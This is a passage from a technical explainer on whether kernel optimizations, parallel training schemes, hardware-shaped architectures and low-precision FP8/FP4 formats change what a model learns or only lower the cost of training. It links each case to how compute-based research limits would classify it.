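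Compilers can also tune a kernel automatically by generating many versions, timing each on the actual chip, and keeping the fastest. Tile size is a typical setting to tune. When Dao and colleagues increased one dimension of FlashAttention's tiles, the running time fell because the kernel made fewer passes over its input. Beyond 256, other factors limited the speed, and still larger tiles would not fit in the on-chip memory. An automatic tuner can find the best tile size from the timings alone, and will find a different one on another chip.

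Expert engineers still outperform compilers in some cases. FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language in which the programmer describes work on tiles and a compiler handles many of the details. Its forward pass compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for its predecessor, which lets people try more variants. In *AVO* (2026), AI agents do the search for variants.

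### Whether the function stays the same

Fusion, tuning and FlashAttention are all meant to be function-preserving, meaning that they leave the mathematical function the same apart from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. BF16, for example, has no number between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. Kernels usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which makes these rounding errors much smaller. Changing the tile size changes the order of some additions, and with it the last digits of the result.

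The order of additions can vary between runs of the same code. In FlashAttention-4's backward pass, several processors add their contributions to the same total in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same chip can produce slightly different parameters. Engineers can force a fixed order to get repeatable results, but this reduces the backward pass's speed by 10 to 15%, according to the developers' *FlashAttention-4* blog post. If regulators required identical bits as proof that two programs compute the same function, two runs of a single program could fail the test.

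Recent kernels also use approximations. FlashAttention-4 computes 10 to 25% of its exponentials with a cubic polynomial whose largest relative error is about 600 times that of the hardware exponential unit. But the kernel then rounds the result to BF16, which introduces a much larger error of up to 0.4% with either method. After rounding, the polynomial and hardware results differ by at most one BF16 step on 99% of inputs.

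Stashuk and colleagues go further by approximating every exponential in the main loop of their non-causal kernel, and the weights in a row may add up to slightly more or less than 1. For causal attention, they round parts of the gradient to a coarser grid, calculate a limit on the error this adds, and have the kernel redo the work more precisely if a check fails. These methods aren't meant to change what a model learns, but "apart from rounding" is starting to include deliberate approximations. A legal test based on that phrase would need to state how much numerical difference it allows.

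The best evidence that such differences are harmless is that GPT-2 small reached the same perplexity on held-out text, 18.2, with all three implementations. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Dao and colleagues also found that the curves matched throughout training. This evidence covers only one kernel in 16-bit training. Rounding errors can make training fail at low precision, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines such a failure in FlashAttention.

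### Longer inputs become affordable

FlashAttention may affect which model a developer trains, even if it has no effect on what a given model learns. Ordinary attention stores the whole score matrix, which quadruples in size when the input length doubles. At 16,384 tokens, one such matrix takes about 0.54 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and a layer with 16 attention heads needs 16 of them for every input. FlashAttention's memory use only doubles when the input length doubles.

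Dao and colleagues used the savings to train GPT-2 small on inputs of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Its perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5, which corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.04. Training took 3.6 days, longer than FlashAttention needed for 1,024-token inputs but less than the 4.7 days Megatron-LM needed for them. In a test on European human rights cases, a model's score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

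A transformer with FlashAttention got 61.4% right on Path-X, a test in which a model reads a 128 × 128 pixel image one pixel at a time and decides whether a path connects two points. Guessing gives 50%, and earlier transformers had either done no better than that or run out of memory.

The exact kernel failed on Path-256, a harder version with 65,536 pixels. Only a variant called block-sparse FlashAttention beat chance, scoring 63.1%. This variant skips parts of the score matrix, so it doesn't compute the same function.

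These results are consistent with the claim that FlashAttention leaves learning alone. The model with 4,096-token inputs is a different function from the one with 1,024-token inputs, and it would have been just as good if somebody had trained it with slow code and enough memory. The lower loss comes from the longer input. FlashAttention made training with that input practical by reducing the time and memory it needed, without changing the function either model computes.

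Faster kernels can make new models affordable, but so can cheaper chips, larger memories and bigger budgets. If affordability were enough to make something algorithmic progress, a cloud provider's price cut would count too. Someone who worries about capabilities may reasonably find this distinction unhelpful, since the better model exists either way. The distinction is also harder to maintain when researchers design a model around what a particular kernel does well, because the function then depends on the engineering.

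### Fewer operations for the same function

Fast matrix multiplication, by contrast, computes the same function with fewer operations but often saves no time.

The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could do it with fewer, as Quanta Magazine (2021) tells the story, and found a way to do it with seven. Write the first matrix as a, b over c, d and the second as e, f over g, h. Strassen's seven products are:

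- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The answer then needs only additions and subtractions:

- top left = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- top right = M₃ + M₅
- bottom left = M₂ + M₄
- bottom right = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

The top right entry, for instance, is af − ah + ah + bh, which equals af + bh, as it should.

For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but raises the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. But the letters can also stand for large blocks of numbers. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so saving one block multiplication in eight outweighs the extra additions. A single round of Strassen's method needs fewer operations in total than the standard method for matrices with more than 15 rows. Applying it repeatedly within the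 blocks reduces the total from about n³ to about n^2.81.

Mathematicians spent decades lowering the exponent for matrix multiplication, and by 2024 they had reached about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a method that achieves it. On 24 November, OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI formalized the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

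Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result "would not change practical computing", because it concerns how operation counts grow as matrices become very large. An exponent leaves out constant factors. If a method needed 1,000 × n^2.25 operations, it would beat the ordinary n³ only for matrices with more than 10,000 rows. According to University of Illinois course notes, an earlier family of methods that improved on Strassen's exponent is similarly less practical because of extra overhead. Months before the 9/4 result, Weinstein (2026) observed in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that it was still hard for fast methods to beat conventional ones in everyday computing.

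The A100's specifications suggest why it is hard to save time even with Strassen's simple method. At peak speed, an ordinary multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 440 microseconds, and one round of Strassen's method saves about 55 of them. But the method adds or subtracts 18 pairs of blocks. If each of these steps reads its input from main memory and writes the result back, together they take about 226 microseconds. On these assumptions, the method only breaks even at around 17,000 rows. A kernel that fused some of the additions into the multiplications would lower this threshold, so the mathematical saving might only be worth having with better systems engineering. Strassen's subtractions can also magnify rounding errors, which matters more in low-precision formats.

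The usual theoretical model, set out in *Fast matrix multiplication* (Filmus, 2017), hides this problem because it counts every instruction equally, whether a number is on the chip or in main memory. Under that model, FlashAttention would look slightly worse than ordinary attention, and the 9/4 method would look like an enormous advance.

| Change | Function computed | Operations performed | Time on the chip | Progress by operations? | Progress by cost? |
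|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing simple steps | Same | Same | Less | No | Yes |
| FlashAttention, same input length | Same, apart from rounding | About 13% more in attention | Less | No | Yes |
| FlashAttention, longer inputs | A different model | More per token | Less than older code needed for short inputs | Only if the lower loss outweighs the extra operations | Yes |
| One round of Strassen's method | Same, apart from rounding | Up to one-eighth fewer | Less only for very large matrices or with well-fused kernels | Yes | Only where it saves time |
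| The 9/4 method | Same, apart from rounding | Fewer for large enough matrices | No practical saving known | Yes | No |

Strassen's method is a problem for the argument that counting operations isolates learning, because it lowers the number of operations without changing what the model learns. One solution is to count the operations the ordinary method would have needed, regardless of how many the chip performs. The 6 × N × D rule already does this, since it depends only on the model's size and the number of training tokens. Under that rule, Strassen's method leaves F unchanged and raises utilization instead. Utilization could even exceed 100%, because the formula would count multiplications the chip never performed.

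Anyone writing a research ban that uses the narrow meaning would therefore have to specify which operations count. If the ban counts the operations the chip performs, it could cover an engineer who makes Strassen's method practical but not the engineer who wrote FlashAttention, although neither changes what a given model learns. If it counts the operations the ordinary method would take, it covers neither engineer.

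## Parallel training and architectures designed around the hardware

A kernel speeds up work on a single chip, but the cost of a large training run also depends on how thousands of chips share the work. Many ways of dividing the work train the model just as one enormous chip would, while others change the learning slightly to save time. Some model designs would be too slow to use without a kernel written for them.

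### Four ways to divide a training step

In each training step, the software computes a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. Developers divide this work among processors in four main ways and usually combine several of them.

Data parallelism gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, an operation *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) calls all-reduce, and all make the same update. This is exact because the gradient for a batch is the average of its examples' gradients. If four examples have gradients of 1, 3, 2 and 6, the average is 3. Two chips with two examples each get 2 and 4, which also average to 3.

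Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips. Suppose a layer must compute 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. One chip can compute 2 × 4 = 8 while another computes 3 × 5 = 15, and they add the results to get 23. *ZipCCL* (2026) points out that the chips must exchange partial results in both the forward and backward passes to produce the same results as an undivided layer.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a run of consecutive layers called a stage. Each stage passes its results to the next, and gradients travel in the opposite direction. A model is a chain of functions, so where the developer divides it doesn't change the result. However, the last stage is idle until the first results arrive, and the first stage has to wait for the last gradients to return. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) lists this idle time, called the bubble, and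 the transfers between stages as the main overheads. Developers shrink the bubble by splitting the batch into micro-batches. With P stages and M micro-batches that all take equally long, each stage is idle for (P − 1) / (M + P − 1) of the time, or about 23% with 8 stages and 24 micro-batches. In the synchronous version, no stage updates its parameters until the whole batch has finished.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, which exchange data twice per layer, first to send tokens to their experts and then to return the results. The output is the same as on one chip if the router ignores where the experts are. The router in the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model did not, because DeepSeek limited how many machines could process each token. The limit reduced traffic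 between machines, but it also affected which experts processed which tokens, so it was part of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the next generation, says that the company removed the limit and redesigned the parallelism to keep training efficient.

Even exact schemes can change the last digits of a result because, as with kernels, the order of the additions may differ. DeepSeek fixes the order so that repeated runs match, and reports a minimal loss of speed. A run on twice as many chips could still give a different result if it grouped the sums differently.

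### Batches that are too large

A developer who doubles the number of chips can split the same batch among them, which leaves learning unchanged, but may prefer to double the batch to keep each chip busy. The model then gets half as many updates from the same amount of text, but each update uses a less noisy gradient. This works well until the gradient is so accurate that more examples barely improve it.

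Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, call the point of diminishing returns the critical batch size. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data, with model size mattering much less. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted formula as:

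B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

B* is the critical batch size and D is the amount of training text, both in tokens. For 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 3.4 million tokens, so training takes about 29,500 updates at that size. Ten times as much data roughly triples the critical batch size, so the number of updates still rises 3.4-fold. Beyond the critical batch size, adding chips through data parallelism saves some time but raises F, the number of operations needed to reach a given loss.

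*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly during training and then levels off, which suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates. Fewer, larger updates can cover the same text, so F need hardly change, and the gain is mostly in time even though the research is about learning.

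### Gradients that arrive late

A pipeline would have no bubble if its stages moved on to the next batch without waiting. The cost is that some gradients would describe parameters that have since changed. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, study a schedule in which every gradient is exactly one step late:

Synchronous: w_(t+1) = w_t − u(g_t)

Delayed: w_(t+1) = w_t − u(g_(t−1))

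Here w_t is the parameters at step t, g_t is the gradient at those parameters, and u is the optimizer's calculation. If a single parameter starts at 1, its gradient equals its own value, and each update subtracts half the gradient, the synchronous rule gives 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards the best value, 0. The delayed rule gives 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, which overshoots 0. Zmushko and colleagues describe asynchronous training as "no longer semantically equivalent" to ordinary training.

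The damage depends greatly on the optimizer. They compared AdamW, for years the standard choice, with the newer Muon. They also tried a correction that, once a late gradient arrives, makes up for the outdated update applied in its place. The figures are losses on held-out text:

| Model and optimizer | Synchronous | One step late | Late, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters, AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |
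| 360 million parameters, Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| 10 billion parameters, Muon | 1.906 | 1.911 | 1.906 |

With AdamW, the delay made the 360-million-parameter model slightly worse than a synchronously trained 135-million-parameter model, which takes about a seventh of the operations to train. Muon and the correction eliminated the penalty at 10 billion parameters.

In an older schedule, each stage updates as soon as it can, so the delay differs between stages and grows as stages are added. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) notes that large runs can have tens or hundreds of stages. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model trained with this kind of schedule did better than its synchronous baseline. But according to Zmushko and colleagues, the same work found that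 loss rose by more than 0.2 with 16 stages.

### Copies that synchronize occasionally

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, trains several copies of a model separately and merges them every H steps. With plain gradient descent, it compares with data parallelism as follows:

| | Synchronous data parallelism | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copy m computes g_m at the shared parameters θ | Copy m computes g_m at its own parameters θ_m |
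| Every step | θ ← θ − γ × average of g_m | θ_m ← θ_m − γ × g_m |
| Every H steps | Nothing more | Δ = average of (θ_old − θ_m), then θ ← Outer(θ_old, Δ), and every copy restarts from θ |

γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and θ_old is the result of the last merge. Outer is a second optimizer that treats Δ as if it were a gradient. If H = 1 and Outer simply subtracts Δ, the two methods are identical. If H = 2, the copies compute their second gradients at different points, and averaging the results doesn't in general recover the gradient at a shared point.

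Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, write that DiLoCo "fundamentally alters training dynamics". They measured the effect with H = 30:

| Method | Loss at 550 million parameters | Loss at 2.4 billion | Loss at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.653 | 2.326 | 2.090 |
| DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2.645 | 2.317 | 2.086 |
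| DiLoCo, 2 copies | 2.657 | 2.323 | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, 4 copies | 2.673 | 2.332 | 2.096 |
| DiLoCo, 8 copies | 2.698 | 2.351 | Not tested |

Their scaling law can be used to convert these differences into operations. In their data-parallel runs, loss is roughly proportional to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters, and operations grow with N² because each model gets 20 tokens per parameter. On that basis, training with eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model takes about 25% more operations than data parallelism to reach the same loss. At 10 billion parameters, four copies take about 6% more and two copies about 4% fewer.

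The single-copy result is the most informative because there is no communication between copies to reduce. DiLoCo still reached a lower loss than data parallelism at every size tested, and larger batches hurt its performance much less. Although DiLoCo was designed to reduce network traffic, it also includes a better optimizer.

In a later version, the copies don't wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for data parallelism, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, against 58.7. In simulations with frequent chip failures, the new version kept the chips usefully busy 88% of the time, against 58%, and the scores stayed close. Benchmark averages are a coarser measure than loss, so a small penalty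 might not show up in them.

They also trained a smaller model on chips of different speeds. When the software waited for updates from all eight copies of the model before merging, the text average was 54.4. When it merged as soon as one copy's update arrived, the average fell to 51.4. Adding a short grace period raised it to 55.3 and still left no chips idle. The length of the wait affected what the model learned, not just how the work was scheduled, because it determined which updates entered the merge.

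### Native Sparse Attention and its successors

To make long inputs cheaper, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, a paper from DeepSeek and two universities, replace attention's comparison of each token with all earlier ones by three smaller comparisons:

- The model summarizes overlapping blocks of 32 tokens and attends to the summaries.
- It uses the scores from the summaries to choose 16 blocks of 64 tokens, and attends to every token in them.
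- It attends to the most recent 512 tokens.

The output is a weighted sum of the three results, with weights that depend on the token. For an input of 65,536 tokens, the last token attends to about 5,632 entries: 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones.

The model selects whole blocks partly because GPUs read neighbouring numbers much faster than scattered ones. Attention also has several "heads" that make separate comparisons, and heads in the same group must use the same blocks, which lets the kernel load each block once for the whole group. Designing for an efficient kernel therefore helped determine the function that the model computes.

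Yuan and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models on 270 billion tokens each, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model had a consistently lower training loss and averaged 0.456 on nine benchmarks, against 0.443 for the full-attention model. On sequences of 65,536 tokens, its attention step was up to nine times as fast in the forward pass and six times as fast in the backward pass as a Triton version of FlashAttention-2.

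A researcher could have discovered the lower loss without the new kernel by computing every attention score in the usual way and then discarding the scores for unselected tokens. But this would have saved no time, and saving time was the main reason for the design.

DeepSeek's next design shows that supposed hardware requirements can change. Yuan and colleagues had argued that selecting individual tokens uses hardware poorly, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) selects them anyway. A small "indexer" scores all earlier tokens, and the model attends to the best 2,048. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) cites DeepSeek's result in a continuing debate over whether sparse attention needs blocks to be fast. The kernel still shaped DeepSeek's model, since all heads have to share the selected entries. For short inputs, DeepSeek found it faster to imitate the sparse model with a masked form of ordinary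 attention, so the same function has two implementations. After further training on about 944 billion tokens, DeepSeek saw no substantial loss of quality relative to the model's full-attention predecessor.

*DeepSeek-V4* alternates between two kinds of layer. One first compresses groups of tokens and then selects among the compressed entries, and the other compresses more heavily. With a million tokens of input, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2. DeepSeek counts operations in 8-bit equivalents, so V4's use of 4-bit numbers may account for part of the reduction.

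### Mamba's scan

A state-space model reads its input in order and stores what it needs in a memory of fixed size, h:

h_t = A × h_(t−1) + B × x_t  and  y_t = C × h_t

x_t is the input at step t and y_t is the output. In earlier models A, B and C were the same for every token. Each output was therefore a weighted sum of past inputs, with fixed weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This is a convolution, which GPUs compute quickly.

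*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) lets B, C and the rate at which the memory fades depend on the current token, so the model can remember an important word and ignore filler. The weights then change from token to token, so the convolution no longer works. According to Gu and Dao, all earlier models of this type kept the weights fixed for efficiency.

Their solution was a parallel scan. Each step multiplies the memory by some number a and adds some number b. Two steps in a row do the same with different numbers:

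(a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) = (a₂ × a₁, a₂ × b₁ + b₂)

The GPU can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 at the same time as steps 3 and 4, then merge the two results. Ten rounds of merging give the final state for 1,024 tokens. The kernel also keeps the large intermediate states in on-chip memory, much as FlashAttention does with attention scores.

Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperscale Lottery*, point out that the scan doesn't change the model's recurrence. For an 880-million-parameter model on an A100, they find that the scan performs 58% more operations in this part of the model than a step-by-step loop but is still 31 times as fast, at 18,002 tokens per second instead of 585.

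The Mamba paper contains a new function and a fast, exact way to compute it. A slow loop would have been enough to test the function on a small problem, but probably not to train a competitive language model. Gu and Dao report that their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

Later versions changed the function itself to suit GPUs. Mamba-2 simplified A so that the chip's matrix units could do the work. Geens and colleagues note that this removed each channel's separate rate of forgetting. *Mamba-3* (2026) performs up to four times as many operations as Mamba-2 when generating a token but takes about as long, because it does the extra operations while the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 1.9 points higher on language tasks. Geens and colleagues estimate that Mamba-3 processes its input 18% more slowly than Mamba-2 on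 a small device with little spare arithmetic capacity.

### Kernels for uneven experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts model rarely gives every expert the same number of tokens, but older software needed groups of equal size. Suppose four experts receive 1,900, 1,100, 700 and 396 tokens. If each expert has room for 1,024, the software drops 952 assignments, and those tokens skip the expert they were assigned to. If it pads every group to 1,900, it processes 3,504 empty rows.

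*MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced kernels that treat the whole calculation as one large matrix made of blocks and skip the empty blocks. With blocks of 128 tokens, the example needs only 256 empty rows and drops no tokens. Training was up to 40% faster than with Tutel, then a leading library for such models.

These kernels preserve the model's function and compute it faster when they replace padding, but when they replace token dropping, they compute a different and probably better model. Mixture-of-experts training was already practical without them, so they made an existing idea more efficient and removed the need to choose between padding and dropping tokens.

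*SonicMoE* (2025) explains that some padding remains because kernels process matrices in tiles of fixed size. An engineer could pad the last tile with zeros, which doesn't change the output, or have the router adjust each expert's share of tokens to fill whole tiles, which sends some tokens to different experts.

### Judging each change

To classify a change to the training software, we can imagine running the old and new programs from the same parameters on the same batch, with no rounding. If the updated parameters match, the change does not affect learning. The four synchronous kinds of parallelism and Mamba's scan pass this test, while late gradients, DiLoCo and sparse attention fail it.

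A change that fails this test isn't necessarily algorithmic progress in the narrow sense. AdamW with late gradients and single-copy DiLoCo both change how a model learns, but the first needs more operations to reach a given loss and the second needs fewer. An asynchronous pipeline could raise F slightly and still lower the cost of a run if it removed enough idle time.

A research field or job title also doesn't determine whether work counts as algorithmic progress. Work on parallelism produced both exact averaging and DiLoCo's outer optimizer. Tri Dao worked on both FlashAttention, which computes an existing function faster, and Mamba, which introduced a new one. Native Sparse Attention is harder to divide because its function and kernel were designed to fit each other. Still, the change in loss came from the function, while the kernel allowed the reduction in comparisons to save time.

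## Whether lower numerical precision changes what a network learns

To find out whether a model learns as much from each token in FP8 or FP4 as in BF16, researchers have to train it both ways and compare the results. An engineer can judge a parallel training scheme by asking whether it would produce the same parameters if computers never rounded, but that test can't distinguish between number formats, because rounding is the only thing a new format changes.

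### Sign, exponent and fraction

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, several hold an exponent, and the rest hold a fraction:

value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)

A format's exponent bits set the range of sizes it can cover, and its fraction bits set how finely it divides the gap between consecutive powers of two.

In binary floating point, 2.6 is written as 2¹ × 1.3, so the fraction to store is 0.3. BF16 has seven fraction bits, so it rounds the fraction to a multiple of 1/128. The nearest is 38/128, which gives 2.59375. The usual kind of FP8 has three fraction bits, and the nearest multiple of 1/8 is 2/8, which gives 2.5. FP4 has one fraction bit and can store only 0 or 1/2, so 2.6 becomes 3.

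| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | 2.6 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2.5996 | 0.02% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | About 3 × 10³⁸ | 2.59375 | 0.2% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.5 | 4% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 15% |

The names in brackets give the number of exponent and fraction bits. Apart from the sign, FP4 can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It would round anything below 0.25 to zero, and many of the numbers in a neural network are much smaller than that.

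### Inside a 4-bit recipe

Developers get round the narrow range by giving neighbouring numbers a shared scaling factor. The chipmaker NVIDIA set out a detailed recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). In its NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale, stored in FP8, and dividing by this scale brings the largest number to about 6. If the largest is 0.03, the scale is 0.005, and a neighbour of 0.013 becomes 0.013 / 0.005 = 2.6, which rounds to 3. The chip then multiplies by the scale to get 0.015. A second scale, for the whole matrix, keeps the block scales within FP8's range.

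MXFP4, another 4-bit format, uses one scale for each block of 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two. After scaling, the largest number in a block may therefore be as small as 3, which leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. Including the block scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

A single outlier can make the other numbers in its block less accurate. If one of the 16 numbers were 0.6, the scale would rise to 0.1, and 0.013 would become 0.13 and round to zero. The recipe reduces this problem with a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a block before rounding them. With two numbers, it replaces a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying the transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the answer unchanged. For example, (3, 1) times (2, 5) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. After mixing, the inputs are (4, 2)/√2 and (7, −3)/√2, and their product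 is (28 − 6)/2, which is also 11. In a block of 16, an outlier of 16 among zeros turns into sixteen numbers of size 4. The software first flips some signs at random, so that a regular pattern in the data is unlikely to survive the mixing. NVIDIA applies the transform only when computing the corrections to the weights, which are the parameters in the model's matrices.

Gradients need a different kind of rounding. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.6 into 3, and if many gradients round in the same direction, their errors add up. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the two neighbouring values:

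probability of rounding up = (z − lower value) / (upper value − lower value)

Stochastic rounding turns 2.6 into 3 with probability 0.6 and into 2 with probability 0.4, so the average is 2.6. The typical error on each number is larger than with rounding to the nearest value. When NVIDIA tried stochastic rounding on the weights or activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged, meaning the loss rose out of control.

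The backward pass causes another difficulty because it uses the transpose of each weight matrix. If the blocks of weights that share a scale ran along rows in one pass and columns in the other, the same weight could round to two different values, and the gradient would be for a slightly different function from the one the forward pass computed. NVIDIA therefore gives each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale for both passes.

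Even with all this, "4-bit training" is a loose name:

| Part of the calculation | Format |
|---|---|
| Inputs to most multiplications by weight matrices, in both passes | FP4 |
| About 15% of those layers, mostly near the end of the model | BF16 |
| Attention, embeddings, normalization and the output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
| Stored weights, accumulated gradients and the optimizer's records | FP32 |

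The stored weights need 32 bits because updates are small. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 would have no effect, even if repeated many times. The software therefore updates a 32-bit copy of the weights and makes a rounded BF16 copy for each multiplication.

FP8 recipes use larger scaling blocks and keep fewer layers in higher precision. NVIDIA's FP8 baseline has one scale for each 128 × 128 square of weights, and keeps only the first block of layers and the last two blocks in BF16. The method follows DeepSeek-V3, which *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) credits with the first successful training of this kind at 671 billion parameters. FP8 also reduces memory use and network traffic. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the saving in activation memory for DeepSeek-V3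 at about 16 gigabytes per GPU, but warns that low precision poses risks to convergence.

### Identical parameters, equal loss, equal abilities

Asking whether low precision changes what a model learns can mean asking whether it changes the trained parameters, the loss the model reaches, or what the model can do. The parameters do change, because the first update already differs in its last digits and each later update starts from slightly different parameters. But two runs of the same BF16 code can also drift apart in this way, so we learn little from a difference in parameters. Comparing the models' loss and abilities is more useful.

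*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports the first long test of 4-bit training. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in the 4-bit format NVFP4, and the same model in FP8 for comparison. During the first 80% of training, while the learning rate was constant, the NVFP4 model's loss on held-out text was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate fell.

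The two models scored about the same on tests:

| Tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Code was the main exception, where the score fell from 59.52 to 56.67, or just under 5%. NVIDIA suspected noise, which is plausible. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two other models three times each with the same recipe, and scores on individual coding tests varied by about 6% on average. Noise of this size could also easily hide a small loss of ability.

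Loss is much less noisy than test scores. It varied by less than 0.07% in those repeated runs, so a gap of 1% is too large to be noise. Agrusa and colleagues combined techniques from several groups into a new NVFP4 recipe and compared it with BF16 over a trillion tokens. The final training loss with NVFP4 was just under 1.2% higher for a model with 8 billion parameters, and just over 0.8% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 NVFP4 recipe, but most test scores for the two recipes differed by less than the noise.

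Agrusa and colleagues also found that short trials are a poor guide to long runs. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4 went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Reaching that point takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations, more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would allow without approval. Model size matters too, since NVIDIA found that the random sign flips helped a model with 12 billion parameters but made no difference to one with 1.2 billion.

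Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, compared ten FP4 recipes with BF16 on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama family, training each for 160 billion tokens. The final training loss was between 0.87% and 6.53% above BF16. Four of the recipes show how much depends on the details:

| Recipe | Training speed relative to BF16 | Training loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's library, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
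| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's library, all blocks | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| MXFP4 with Hu's kernels and a Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% |
| MXFP4 with Hu's kernels and no Hadamard transform | 2.01 | 6.53% |

The last two recipes use the same 4-bit format and run at nearly the same speed, but the version without the transform had three times the excess loss. (Hu's kernels also let each chip process a larger batch at once, so the format doesn't account for all of their speed.)

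The ranking changed when Hu used other measures. On a separate set of text, the MXFP4 model with the transform had a lower loss than the BF16 model, 2.423 against 2.430. It also scored highest on two of the four ability tests, while BF16 scored highest on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All the models scored between 23.7% and 28.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so BF16's lead there means little. Hu ran each recipe once, and stopped at about the point where Agrusa and colleagues found that rankings were still changing. The experiment is good evidence that a bad recipe makes a model worse, but weak evidence about which of the good recipes is best.

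### Models trained in FP8 and FP4

Developers have since used 4-bit training for full-scale models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super and then Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Its training therefore took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

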